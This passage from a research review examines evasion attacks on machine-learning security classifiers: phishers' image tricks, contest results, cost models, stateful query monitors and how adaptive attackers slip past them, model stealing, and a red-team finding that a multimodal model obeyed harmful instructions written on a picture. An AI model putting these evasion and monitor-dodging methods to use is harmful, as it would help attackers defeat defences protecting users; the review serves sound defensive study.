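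In a Twitter discussion about malware in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, argued that finding an altered file that passes is much easier than building a tool that turns out many different files with no common trait for defenders to recognise. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, though this was not a measured result. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that the published attacks were never meant to beat a complete antivirus product, and that exposing weak models still makes attackers' work harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think both have a point, because Berlin has mass attacks in mind while many researchers assume a subtle attacker in their papers.

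### What phishers do to their pages

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined the 9,174 uncertain cases from the commercial phishing detector described earlier. These cases came from the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022.

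The researchers looked through screenshots of the pages for possible deliberate evasions and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing 4,600 pages. The other 98% had confused the detector only because they differed from its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo. Two of the researchers analysed the 100 candidates separately and then compared their conclusions.

The tricks were simple. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. A few pages misspelled words such as "password". Many pages combined several tricks, some of which phishers have used for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

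Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these pages are unlikely to come from gradient computations, but say they cannot be certain. A screenshot would look much the same whether a phisher blurred a logo on a hunch or used a program to work out how much blurring would lower the score. Apruzzese and colleagues have published all 100 screenshots, so others can check their interpretation.

### What the contests say about cost

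The group's third case study is a phishing contest that security practitioners organised in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same to a visitor but scored below 0.1 with all seven detectors. They could make unlimited queries and saw a score each time. The organisers ranked them by number of successful evasions and then by fewest queries. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions.

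| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The first-placed team, two scientists from Kaspersky, and the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, both relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The winners were almost twice as efficient in queries but may have been far less efficient in time. Two people over 42 days makes 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed contestant's 12. Both totals are upper limits, because nobody recorded the hours worked. Still, the comparison supports the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that counting queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort in research, is an oversimplification.

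The contest gives less support to the idea that relying on expertise always takes less effort. The fourth-placed team probably automated its search. It reached the same perfect score, and Apruzzese and colleagues think this took little human effort. The winners reported that they had also considered training a substitute to copy the detectors, which would have taken many queries. They gave up the idea because the leading query count was already too low to beat that way. The rules rewarded using few queries, which pushed contestants towards manual work. An attacker who could query for free and unobserved might well choose the automated search.

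Simple methods won more clearly in a 2020 malware contest. The best competing detector, designed to withstand attackers who query it, stopped 77% of the altered malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program.

Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, reached a similar conclusion about newer systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. For example, one model that accepted text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. Gradient-based methods also need a lot of computing and, typically, full access to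 the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Because Microsoft employees ran these tests, and ran them on the safety training of generative models rather than on malware or phishing detectors, the results are evidence that simple methods are often enough, but not of what criminals choose.

### Three papers out of 88

Researchers should measure the cost of evasion if it decides whether attackers try it. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave the cost of an attack in money. One misled object detectors with light from projectors, some of which cost a few hundred dollars. The other two put the cost of their queries to commercial services at a few dollars.

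None of the three counted human labour, which is probably by far the largest expense. About a quarter of the 88 papers did not mention cost. The papers were also far from security practice in other ways. Of the 88, 63% ran their experiments on images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and about 20% attacked a real deployed system.

This gap weakens both sides of the debate. A researcher who reports an attack that used a few dollars of queries has not shown that the attack is cheap. The economic position that such attacks are expensive has very few measured costs behind it, and relies mainly on the contests and practitioners' judgement.

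### When evasion pays

A small calculation shows how much depends on what the attacker is after. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose a spammer sends N messages, each delivered message earns v dollars on average, and an evasion raises the share delivered from p₀ to p₁. The evasion is then worth

N × (p₁ − p₀) × v.

Suppose a spammer sends 100,000 messages, evasion raises the share delivered from 2% to 10%, and each delivered message earns $0.05. The evasion then brings in an extra 100,000 × 0.08 × $0.05 = $400. If developing it takes an expert 12 days at $500 a day, it costs $6,000, and the spammer loses $5,600.

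The same calculation gives a different result for an intruder with one target worth $1,000,000. If the evasion raises the chance of success from 2% to 10%, it is worth 0.08 × $1,000,000 = $80,000, which leaves $74,000 after paying the expert $6,000.

The attacker also has to compare the evasion with the next best option. For example, a simple trick such as blurring a logo might cost $50 and raise the rate to 8%.

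| Profit compared with doing nothing | 100,000 spam messages | One target worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trick (2% to 8%, cost $50) | $250 | $59,950 |
| Expert evasion (2% to 10%, cost $6,000) | −$5,600 | $74,000 |

The spammer does best with the simple trick. If defenders learn to block it, the spammer should give up, because the expert evasion costs more than it earns. The intruder does best with the expert evasion whether or not defenders block the simple trick. Blocking simple tricks can therefore deter mass crime without changing a well-funded intruder's plans.

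The spammer could recover the $6,000 if one evasion served many campaigns. At $400 each, that would take 15 campaigns, and the evasion would have to keep working for all 1.5 million messages. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that attackers can automate optimised attacks and produce altered files on a large scale, so later files cost much less than the first. Whether spammers recover their investment then depends on how quickly defenders respond. Few will if Berlin is right that defenders need only hours, but many could if defenders need months.

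Even an intruder may have a cheaper option than evasion, such as logging in with a stolen password. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the security adage that "real hackers don't break in, they log in". Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew a similar lesson from an earlier red-team exercise at Microsoft, where ordinary access controls and permissions remained the most important protection for machine learning systems. Anderson later co-wrote the paper with Apruzzese, so the two sources are not independent. States have larger budgets than criminals, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that these are also limited.

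A defender can't work out how much to spend from the attacker's profit, because the victim's loss can be quite different. If a company refuses to pay a ransom, the attacker earns nothing and the company may still lose its data. Preventing an attack can therefore be well worth the money even if the attacker would profit little from it.

### Attacks that leave no record

On the economic view, sophisticated evasion should be rare, and the public record seems consistent with this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and gives several reasons to discount them. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.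 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also says there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not report a new search.

Incident databases undercount quiet attacks because successful ones are not recorded. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 simple evasions and 100 optimised ones, and defenders discover half of the simple ones but only 1% of the optimised ones. The database would contain 500 simple evasions and one optimised one. Optimised evasions would make up 9% of the total but only 0.2% of the database.

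The phishing study has a gap of this kind because the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. Pages that it confidently passed never reached an analyst, so the researchers didn't see them. Someone who optimises a page against a score will try to push that score well into the benign range, as the contestants had to do by getting below 0.1. The study was therefore least likely to include the most successful evasions.

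This gap probably doesn't make the record useless for mass phishing. A large campaign has many victims, some of whom complain, and defenders can then trace the pages that got through. But a single intrusion may have only one victim, who never finds out. The record is therefore least reliable for targeted attacks, where, based on the calculation, an expensive evasion seems most likely to be worth its cost.

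Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title. They call the demand for certainty a "probatio diabolica", a proof that nobody can supply, because the only sure way to learn how an attacker made a page would be to ask the attacker. They want forensic methods that could tell an optimised input from a lucky guess, and they allow in their conclusion that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients". They still doubt it, because attackers have no reason to use a harder method while an easier one works. That is a good reason to expect few gradient-based attacks on ordinary phishing detectors, but it is based on attackers' incentives rather than on observed attacks.

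### Simple tricks are also evasion

A phisher who blurs a logo to get past a detector has carried out an evasion attack in the sense this report uses. Apruzzese and colleagues also want "evasion" to describe the attacker's goal, whatever the method, and they say that phishers try to evade image classifiers and have some success. Their study is evidence against the claim that attackers use gradients, but it supports the claim that attackers evade deployed classifiers. The success was only partial for the 100 pages they analysed, because the detector had sent all of them to an analyst instead of passing them.

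Simple manual tricks also seem easy to replace when detectors are retrained to catch them. In *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) describe entering the 2022 phishing contest. They first tried the approach that had won the year before, but it scored only 20 points out of 80, and the new detectors appeared to have learned from it. They then devised another manual disguise, which also mixed in material from an innocent website, and came third with 46 points. Of their 80 scores, 67 fell below the detection threshold, but some of the altered pages no longer looked the same as the originals and earned no points.

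Evasion does not depend on gradients either. In their Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues respond to the title claim by noting that an attacker who does not compute gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. The gradient mainly saves work by showing which changes are worth trying. Gilmer and colleagues tested an even cruder attack on what was then the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits. They drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of only six queries to cause an error. The change was obvious, but the digit was still readable.

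The rarity of an attack is also poor evidence that it is infeasible. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that real attackers seldom use expensive methods against generative models because cheap ones still work. If so, attackers might use expensive methods more often if defences improved or expert labour became cheaper. The Gmail study shows that the expensive method can already work against a deployed system, at least for skilled researchers with a public copy of one of its models.

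The economic argument is convincing for mass crime, because spammers and phishers need volume, earn little per message and have simple tricks that work well enough. It is much weaker for targeted intrusion. The case studies cover spam, bulk phishing and contests, and none involves an intruder with one valuable target and time to prepare. Such an intruder may still prefer a stolen password, but if the classifier is the main obstacle, a few thousand dollars of expert work is unlikely to deter them.

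## The case that the search for an evasion can be detected

An attacker with the resources to search for an evasion may still get caught searching. Finding an evasion usually takes many attempts, and if the attacker submits them to the real classifier, its provider receives every one. On this view, defenders can tolerate a classifier that can be fooled if they notice the attacker early enough to act.

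A defender can look for traces of evasion in the altered object or in the series of queries that produced it. Recognising an altered object is almost as hard as classifying it correctly. The queries are more promising because they show how each attempt relates to the ones before it.

### Traces in the altered object

A classifier can be allowed to reject an input as suspicious instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this option at most doubles the size of change a defence can withstand, if computing time does not matter. This holds even though rejecting an input seems easier than labelling it, since the classifier only has to recognise that something is wrong.

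Call a classifier with this option a detector. It is robust for an input at distance ε if it labels the unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. An ordinary robust classifier cannot reject anything, so it has to label every altered version correctly. Tramèr turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, in two steps:

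1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

If an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2, the search within ε/2 of the altered version will find at least one input the detector accepts, because the original is in that range. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε from the original. At that distance the detector either rejects an input or labels it correctly, so the label must be right. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε.

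The construction is impractical for building a neural network classifier because the search in the second step would take far too long. Tramèr uses it to check published claims. The construction needs no extra training data, and some evidence suggests that a lack of data limits classifiers' robustness more than a lack of computing power does. An extraordinarily robust classifier would therefore be nearly as surprising if it were slow as if it were fast.

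Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors for altered images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One claim implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers reported tests only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors with attacks designed for them.

The proof also partly extends the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to classifiers that can answer "don't know". If no classifier, however slow, can be robust at distance ε/2, then no detector can be robust at distance ε. The hardness results of Bubeck and colleagues do not carry over in this way, because they concern only what an efficient learner can find.

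The theorem is less informative for malware because it assumes that the distance between two inputs is the same in both directions. An attacker can easily add unused code to a program but may be unable to remove code that the program needs. If distance measures the attacker's effort, the distance from the original program to the altered one may therefore be short while the distance back is long, and the search in the second step could fail.

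Experiments on images show how much the traces vary from one attack to another. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used four attacks to make a classifier label cats as dogs. For each attack they trained a detector to separate altered pictures from originals by their frequency patterns. They also asked 127 people to rate how altered the pictures looked.

| Attack | Detector's AUC | Share of ratings "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
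|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 82% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 63% |

The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random original, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The Square Attack, one of the two that needed the fewest queries, was easy for both the detector and people to spot. More than half of the participants called its changes "very much visible". SimBA-DCT was also fast, but people found its changes hard to see, and the detector caught only about 47% of its pictures, though without false alarms.

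Panebianco and colleagues designed an attack, ECLIPSE, that completely escaped the detector, even though they had trained the detector on pictures made by ECLIPSE. The attack needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, and they acknowledge that an attacker might have to spread those queries over several accounts. An attacker who uses ECLIPSE to hide the traces in the picture therefore leaves a longer record of queries.

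### What a flagged query costs

How much such a trail matters depends on how the provider responds to each query. Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the small amount of a resource that every query uses, such as bandwidth or part of a daily upload limit. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the penalty for each one, such as a step towards losing the account.

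Researchers had designed earlier attacks only to keep the total number of queries (Q_total) low, even if half or more were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compared two of these attacks under the same limit on the change to any pixel. HopSkipJump typically needed 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged, while RayS needed 328, of which 244 were flagged. A larger share of RayS's queries were flagged (74% against 50%), but it would have cost an attacker much less because it needed so few queries overall.

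The share of flagged queries is high because an attacker who sees only verdicts learns most from inputs near the classifier's boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions between a picture that passes and one that is flagged. An efficient search tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. This takes about ten queries, and the classifier flags about five of them.

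A more cautious attacker could start from the picture that passes and move one position at a time. That takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Taking large steps first and then small ones is a compromise that needs at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. The choice resembles the egg-drop puzzle, which involves finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using only one or two eggs.

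Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 by adapting existing attacks in this way. The effect on the total number of queries varied greatly. One version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and also needed 8% fewer unflagged ones. But for attacks that minimise the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel, the stealthiest versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total.

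A hypothetical, stealthier version of HopSkipJump illustrates when such a trade is worthwhile. Under the measure of overall change, the original attack needed 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries. If the stealthier version divided the first number by 1.5 and multiplied the second by 350, it would need about 635 flagged and 280,000 unflagged queries.

- Flagged queries fall from 953 to 635, a saving of about 318.
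- Unflagged queries rise by 799 × 349, or about 279,000.
- The attacker breaks even if a flagged query costs 279,000 / 318, or about 880, times as much as an unflagged one.

This combines the low ends of two reported ranges, and perhaps no single attack achieved both. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a stealthier version of HopSkipJump on ordinary photographs. It cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but multiplied unflagged ones by 1,419. Those figures give a break-even ratio of about 3,300.

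Real penalties may be in this range. Facebook allowed 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means five to ten. From such policies they estimate that one flagged query harms an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. The stealthier HopSkipJump would be worth using in part of that range, though the researchers think such attacks need further improvement to be realistic.

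RayS is a more practical threat. In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, the original attack needed 225 queries to reach a given size of change to the image, and 172 of them were flagged. The stealthier version needed 311 queries to reach the same size, but only 79 were flagged. The detector imposed no penalty for flagged queries, but if each account lasted for seven of them, the stealthier version would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

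An attacker who ignores unflagged queries can use up more accounts on them than on flagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers a stealthy attack that sends a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X, formerly Twitter, suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. But if the attacker also opens a new account after every 2,400 posts, the million unflagged queries use up about 400.

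Their own method adjusts the search to the cost ratio. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point one tenth of the way from the passing picture to the flagged one, instead of the midpoint. Across a range of cost ratios, this and a similar change to another part of the attack improved on earlier methods by up to 40%. Break-even figures such as 880 therefore apply only to particular attacks, and better methods can lower the cost of a stealthy attack.

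### Detecting the pattern of a search

Counting flagged queries takes only an ordinary log, but it will largely miss an attacker who stays on the benign side of the boundary. Stateful detection looks for signs of a search in the sequence of queries, whether or not the classifier flags them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first such defence against evasion that they knew of. Their idea was that an attacker submits many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users seldom do. The defence works as follows:

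1. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, chosen so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers even if one has been rotated or brightened. The monitor stores these numbers for each account.
2. When a new query arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, submitted in random order, would trigger it.
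4. The provider closes the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker cannot tell which query raised the alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on small pictures in ten categories. Two standard attacks always found an evasion, but one raised an average of 288 alarms on the way and the other 6,377. The monitor clears its record after an alarm and needs 50 stored queries before it can raise another, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. Both attacks came close to that rate.

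An attacker would need a new account after each alarm, so the number of alarms indicates how many accounts an evasion requires. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that disguised each query to look unlike the previous ones. The most effective of these succeeded 76% of the time and raised 97 alarms per evasion. A different approach, which relied partly on a substitute model, raised 82 alarms per evasion but succeeded only 14% of the time.

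Disguising the queries also made the search harder. When one attack changed the brightness of its queries more, its success rate fell from 55% to 43%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13,500 to 24,500. Attackers learn less about the picture they care about from the answers to heavily disguised queries.

A patient attacker could avoid alarms by waiting until the monitor has deleted the earlier queries. If it stores queries for 100 hours and the attacker has to wait 97 times, one evasion takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it stores only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can displace the suspicious ones by sending 10,000 harmless ones each time. At the prices of a Google image service in 2019, that would have cost about $1,500 per evasion, compared with about $20 without the monitor. Both estimates assume, in the attacker's favour, that the attacker knows when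 the next alarm is due.

A cost of $1,500 would deter the spammer in the earlier calculation, who gains $400 from an evasion, but not the intruder whose target is worth $1 million. A delay of a year might deter both. The provider would pay at most $0.14 per user per month to store the queries for 100 hours, so the monitor is cheap to run if it raises few false alarms.

### Many accounts and innocent lookalikes

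Needing 97 accounts deters an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. An attacker with enough cheap accounts can also divide the search among them so that none builds up a suspicious history. Later defences therefore compare each query with those from all users. One of them, Blacklight, rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones. It clears its records once a day, but its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

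When a monitor compares queries from all users, an innocent query can resemble other people's queries as well as the same user's earlier ones. A surveillance camera that sends a stream of nearly identical frames looks much like an attacker making small changes to a picture. Thousands of people uploading the same popular photograph could also look like an attack. Chen and colleagues accept that even their monitor's 0.1% false-positive rate might be too high for a real service.

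Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In their model, the monitor treats two queries as related if the distance between their encodings is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches attackers who take larger steps, but also links more unrelated queries from innocent users.

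Let f be the false-positive rate and M the average distance between two innocent queries. Let K be the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the encoding can stretch distances. If the attacker adds random noise to each query, then

detection rate ≤ the probability that the size of the noise is at most K × M / (1 − f).

The limit on detection loosens as false positives increase and tightens as the attacker's noise grows. The limit is weak at the low false-positive rates that providers want. With K = 1 and M = 10, cutting the false-positive rate f from 1% to 0.1% lowers the cutoff for noise size, K × M / (1 − f), only from 10.10 to 10.01, so the probability hardly changes.

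Hooda and colleagues ran more informative experiments, testing two existing defences on two large image collections. With either defence, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives, and the trade-off became worse as the attacker's queries grew more varied. A defender therefore has to accept more false positives to keep detecting an attacker who varies the queries.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), by the same six researchers, reports that adaptive attackers raised their success rate against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image datasets. Every refusal helps the attacker by revealing something about how similar queries must be for the defence to refuse them.

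### Using more than similarity

Two later proposals are meant to avoid the trade-off by using information that a comparison of two queries leaves out. The first, *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, forming a network. An attacker's search tends to form a tree in this network, with a cluster of queries around one picture, then a step to a new picture and another cluster around that. Ordinary queries don't form this pattern. The whole sequence can therefore look suspicious even if every step is large enough to pass as unrelated.

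Against the adaptive attack from the previous study, this defence let 4.08% of attempts succeed, compared with 77.63% and 87.72% for two older defences. Its false-positive rate was 0.04%. However, both adaptive strategies tested were older than the defence. An attacker who knew about the network analysis could try to break up the tree, for example by switching between several unrelated searches, and the results do not show how well the defence would work against this.

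The second proposal uses the order of the classifier's scores. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) first group similar queries by comparing a secret random selection of image regions, so that an attacker cannot easily tailor queries to the comparison. They then check whether the scores in each group depend on earlier ones. An attacker chooses each query in response to previous answers, so the scores should follow a pattern over time. The frames of an ordinary surveillance video are also similar, but the researchers expect the frames' scores to be independent of one another. This second check allows the first to use a looser test of similarity.

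In experiments, the method found every attack sequence with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, whereas an earlier system found 97% of them with a false-positive rate of 42%. This is a large improvement, but a 6% rate in practice would still mean 600 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless sequences. The assumption about video also looks doubtful when the picture changes gradually. For instance, the scores could rise steadily as a person walks towards the camera, without an attacker steering them.

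Most of this evidence comes from images, and similarity is a weaker clue for malware. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, explain that an attacker can add large amounts of code that never runs, which makes two versions of a program look very different without changing what they do. Comparable changes would ruin an image. But the program has to keep the features that make it work, so successive versions still share an unusual number of features.

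Their monitor therefore combines several indicators: how close a query is to earlier ones, how many features they share, whether the program has an abnormal number of features, and how poorly it fits the pattern of legitimate programs. Another model uses these indicators to detect attacks. The monitor pools queries from all accounts, and when it detects an attack it returns "malware", so that the attacker may not realise the monitor exists.

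Rashid and Such report that the monitor cut the success rate of query attacks on Android and Windows malware detectors by more than 80%. Even an attacker who knew exactly how it worked did not achieve significant evasion. But the attacks in these tests changed lists of features instead of real programs, with rules to exclude changes that would probably break a program. The simulated ordinary users also submitted random programs from a dataset. A software company that scans every new build of its product would send queries that are much more alike, and might set off false alarms as the surveillance camera does.

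### A parallel from model copying

Attackers who copy a language model also risk detection. They collect its answers to many questions, often spreading the questions over many accounts, and train a smaller model on those answers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated copying campaigns to real chat traffic to measure what attackers lose by hiding. The monitor caught undisguised campaigns in 86% to 100% of the later weeks reserved for the final test. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the smaller model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did.

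This is a rare measurement of what it takes to stay covert, but the figure does not apply to evasion, because an evader may need only one object that passes, while a copier needs thousands of useful answers. The colluding accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests, far more than on a large service. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

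The study also describes a limit on detection that probably applies to evasion. Ordinary users sometimes act alike too, so a monitor can pick out a campaign only if the campaign looks more unusual than every innocent group active that week. For example, customers who tested a model with a standard set of questions set off the monitor about as often as copiers did.

### Searches that a monitor cannot see

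Some attackers make too few queries to reveal a pattern. The winning team in the 2021 phishing contest used 320 queries for ten pages, an average of 32 per page. A monitor that compares each query with the 50 most similar earlier ones might well miss such a short search. Expertise in how web pages work can therefore help an attacker avoid detection by a query monitor, as well as save effort.

An attacker who does not care which malicious object gets through may not search. Chen and colleagues note that their image classifier was 92% accurate, so anyone who wanted just one error could expect to find it after about 13 unrelated pictures. Checking queries for similarity would not catch this attacker, although counting flagged queries might.

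Monitoring can't detect a search that the attacker runs offline, on a private copy of the classifier or on a substitute. Transfer attacks, which are developed on a substitute, succeed less often than attacks fitted to the real classifier. If the attacker has to build the substitute from the real classifier's answers, some of those queries are likely to be flagged, and the attacker again faces the costs described above. An attacker with an exact copy avoids those costs, and in the Gmail study a monitor on Gmail's servers would have had almost nothing to compare.

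## How attackers get access to deployed classifiers, and what it gains them

The argument that evasion is unavoidable depends on the attacker already having access to the classifier, and critics doubt that many real attackers do. The evidence suggests that outsiders can often submit inputs to a model but can seldom inspect it. In several known cases, however, outsiders learned much more about a security classifier than its developers meant to reveal.

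### How often outsiders can query or inspect a model

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both obtain their model and submit inputs to it. Another 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model, and 48.1% said outsiders could not query the model at all.

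The survey's respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could make. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with the number of queries that 11 published evasion attacks need when they work without the model's parameters.

| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
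| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Among practitioners who allowed any queries, about a third set a limit below 100 and another third set no limit. Most published attacks need more queries than the strictest limits allow, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries would still be possible against about 24% of the practitioners' models. Strict limits also do less to stop a skilled person than an automated search. A limit of 100 queries per page would not have stopped the winners of the 2021 phishing contest, who needed far fewer.

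Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed models may help explain why researchers find few AI security incidents. The economic explanation is instead that attackers could use sophisticated methods but prefer cheaper ones. The two explanations could both be true, since having to gain access would add to the cost of an attack.

The survey is less informative about security classifiers than about AI in general, because only 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. A medical model may serve a single hospital, but a spam filter has to accept messages from strangers, so anyone can send it an input. The sender may never learn the verdict, however. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents described this kind of access, where outsiders could submit inputs but saw no outputs.

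The answers also cover only the access that practitioners knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. For example, an antivirus developer who ships an encrypted model inside a product might honestly answer that outsiders have no access to it. The researchers found no link between how much practitioners knew about AI security and how much access they gave, and they suspect that access depends on other factors, such as the company's business model.

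### A substitute built from published details

An attacker who can't inspect a classifier may know enough about its design and training data to build a similar one. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested this on PDFrate, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate was a research project, and its developers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features. They had also named the type of model, a random forest, in which many simple decision trees vote on the verdict. One of its training sets, with 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, was public too.

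Šrndić and Laskov divide what an attacker may know about a classifier into three parts: the features, the training data and the learning algorithm. They tested only attackers who knew the features, because they knew of no technique for attacking without that knowledge. These attackers had some control over about 67 of the 202 features. They could set about half of these freely and could only increase the other half.

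The researchers altered 100 malicious files that PDFrate had originally scored at almost 100%. An attacker who knew only which features PDFrate uses could lower the median score to about 33%. One who also knew the type of model and had the training data could lower it to about 28%, so most of the benefit came from knowing the features. If PDFrate labels a file malicious when more than half of its decision trees vote that way, a median of 33% means at least half of the altered files would pass.

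Šrndić and Laskov think an attacker does better to search offline on a substitute classifier than to test files on the real service, where the operator might notice. PDFrate's developers had proposed defending it by adding examples of the expected attack to the training data. This worked against that exact attack, but the detection rate fell below 10% when the researchers used a different one.

Few companies document their detectors as fully as PDFrate's developers did. Without such documentation, an attacker can try model stealing, which means submitting many inputs to the classifier and training a substitute on its answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Most of the experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, with an especially large number between 10,000 and 50,000. Only a few used fewer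 than 1,000. Attacks that used artificial images instead of real ones usually needed millions of queries.

Deployed models may allow fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100, and a monitor can cut off a suspicious user after about 100. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the attacks needing millions of queries are probably useless under such limits. Their review takes the limits from the 2024 survey, whose lead author also co-wrote the review, so the two are not independent evidence. The survey also found that about 16% of practitioners set no limit. Needing many queries would hinder an attack on those practitioners' models only if the queries cost too much or attracted attention.

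The review also concerns copying a product, which is harder than evading one. Copying requires a substitute that gives the right answer on most inputs, while evading a malware detector only requires one that makes similar errors on altered malware. The review cites an experiment in which, for the same number of queries, copying a model's behaviour on some of its categories worked better than copying all of it. An evader may therefore need fewer queries than a thief, but how many fewer can't be estimated from the review. Only 12 of the papers reported how often evasions built on the substitute also fooled the original. Their success rates are not comparable, because the largest changes they allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 and larger changes make it easier to fool the original.

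Kaspersky ran a more relevant test on malware in 2021. Its researchers acted as an attacker who could see how the antivirus product computed its features and could scan any file with it. They collected files that the original network had not trained on, labelled them with the product's verdicts, and trained several substitute models of different designs. Evasions developed on a substitute worked about as well against the original network as those developed directly on it, and sometimes better. The main disadvantage was that the search took more steps. The attacker needed a large collection of files but not the network's parameters.

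### Models inside the product

An antivirus product that makes decisions on the user's computer has to carry some of its rules and models with it. Kaspersky describes three ways to build such a product:

- The whole model runs on the user's computer, where an attacker can extract it.
- The user's computer calculates the features and sends them to a model on the company's servers. The attacker can study the features but not the model.
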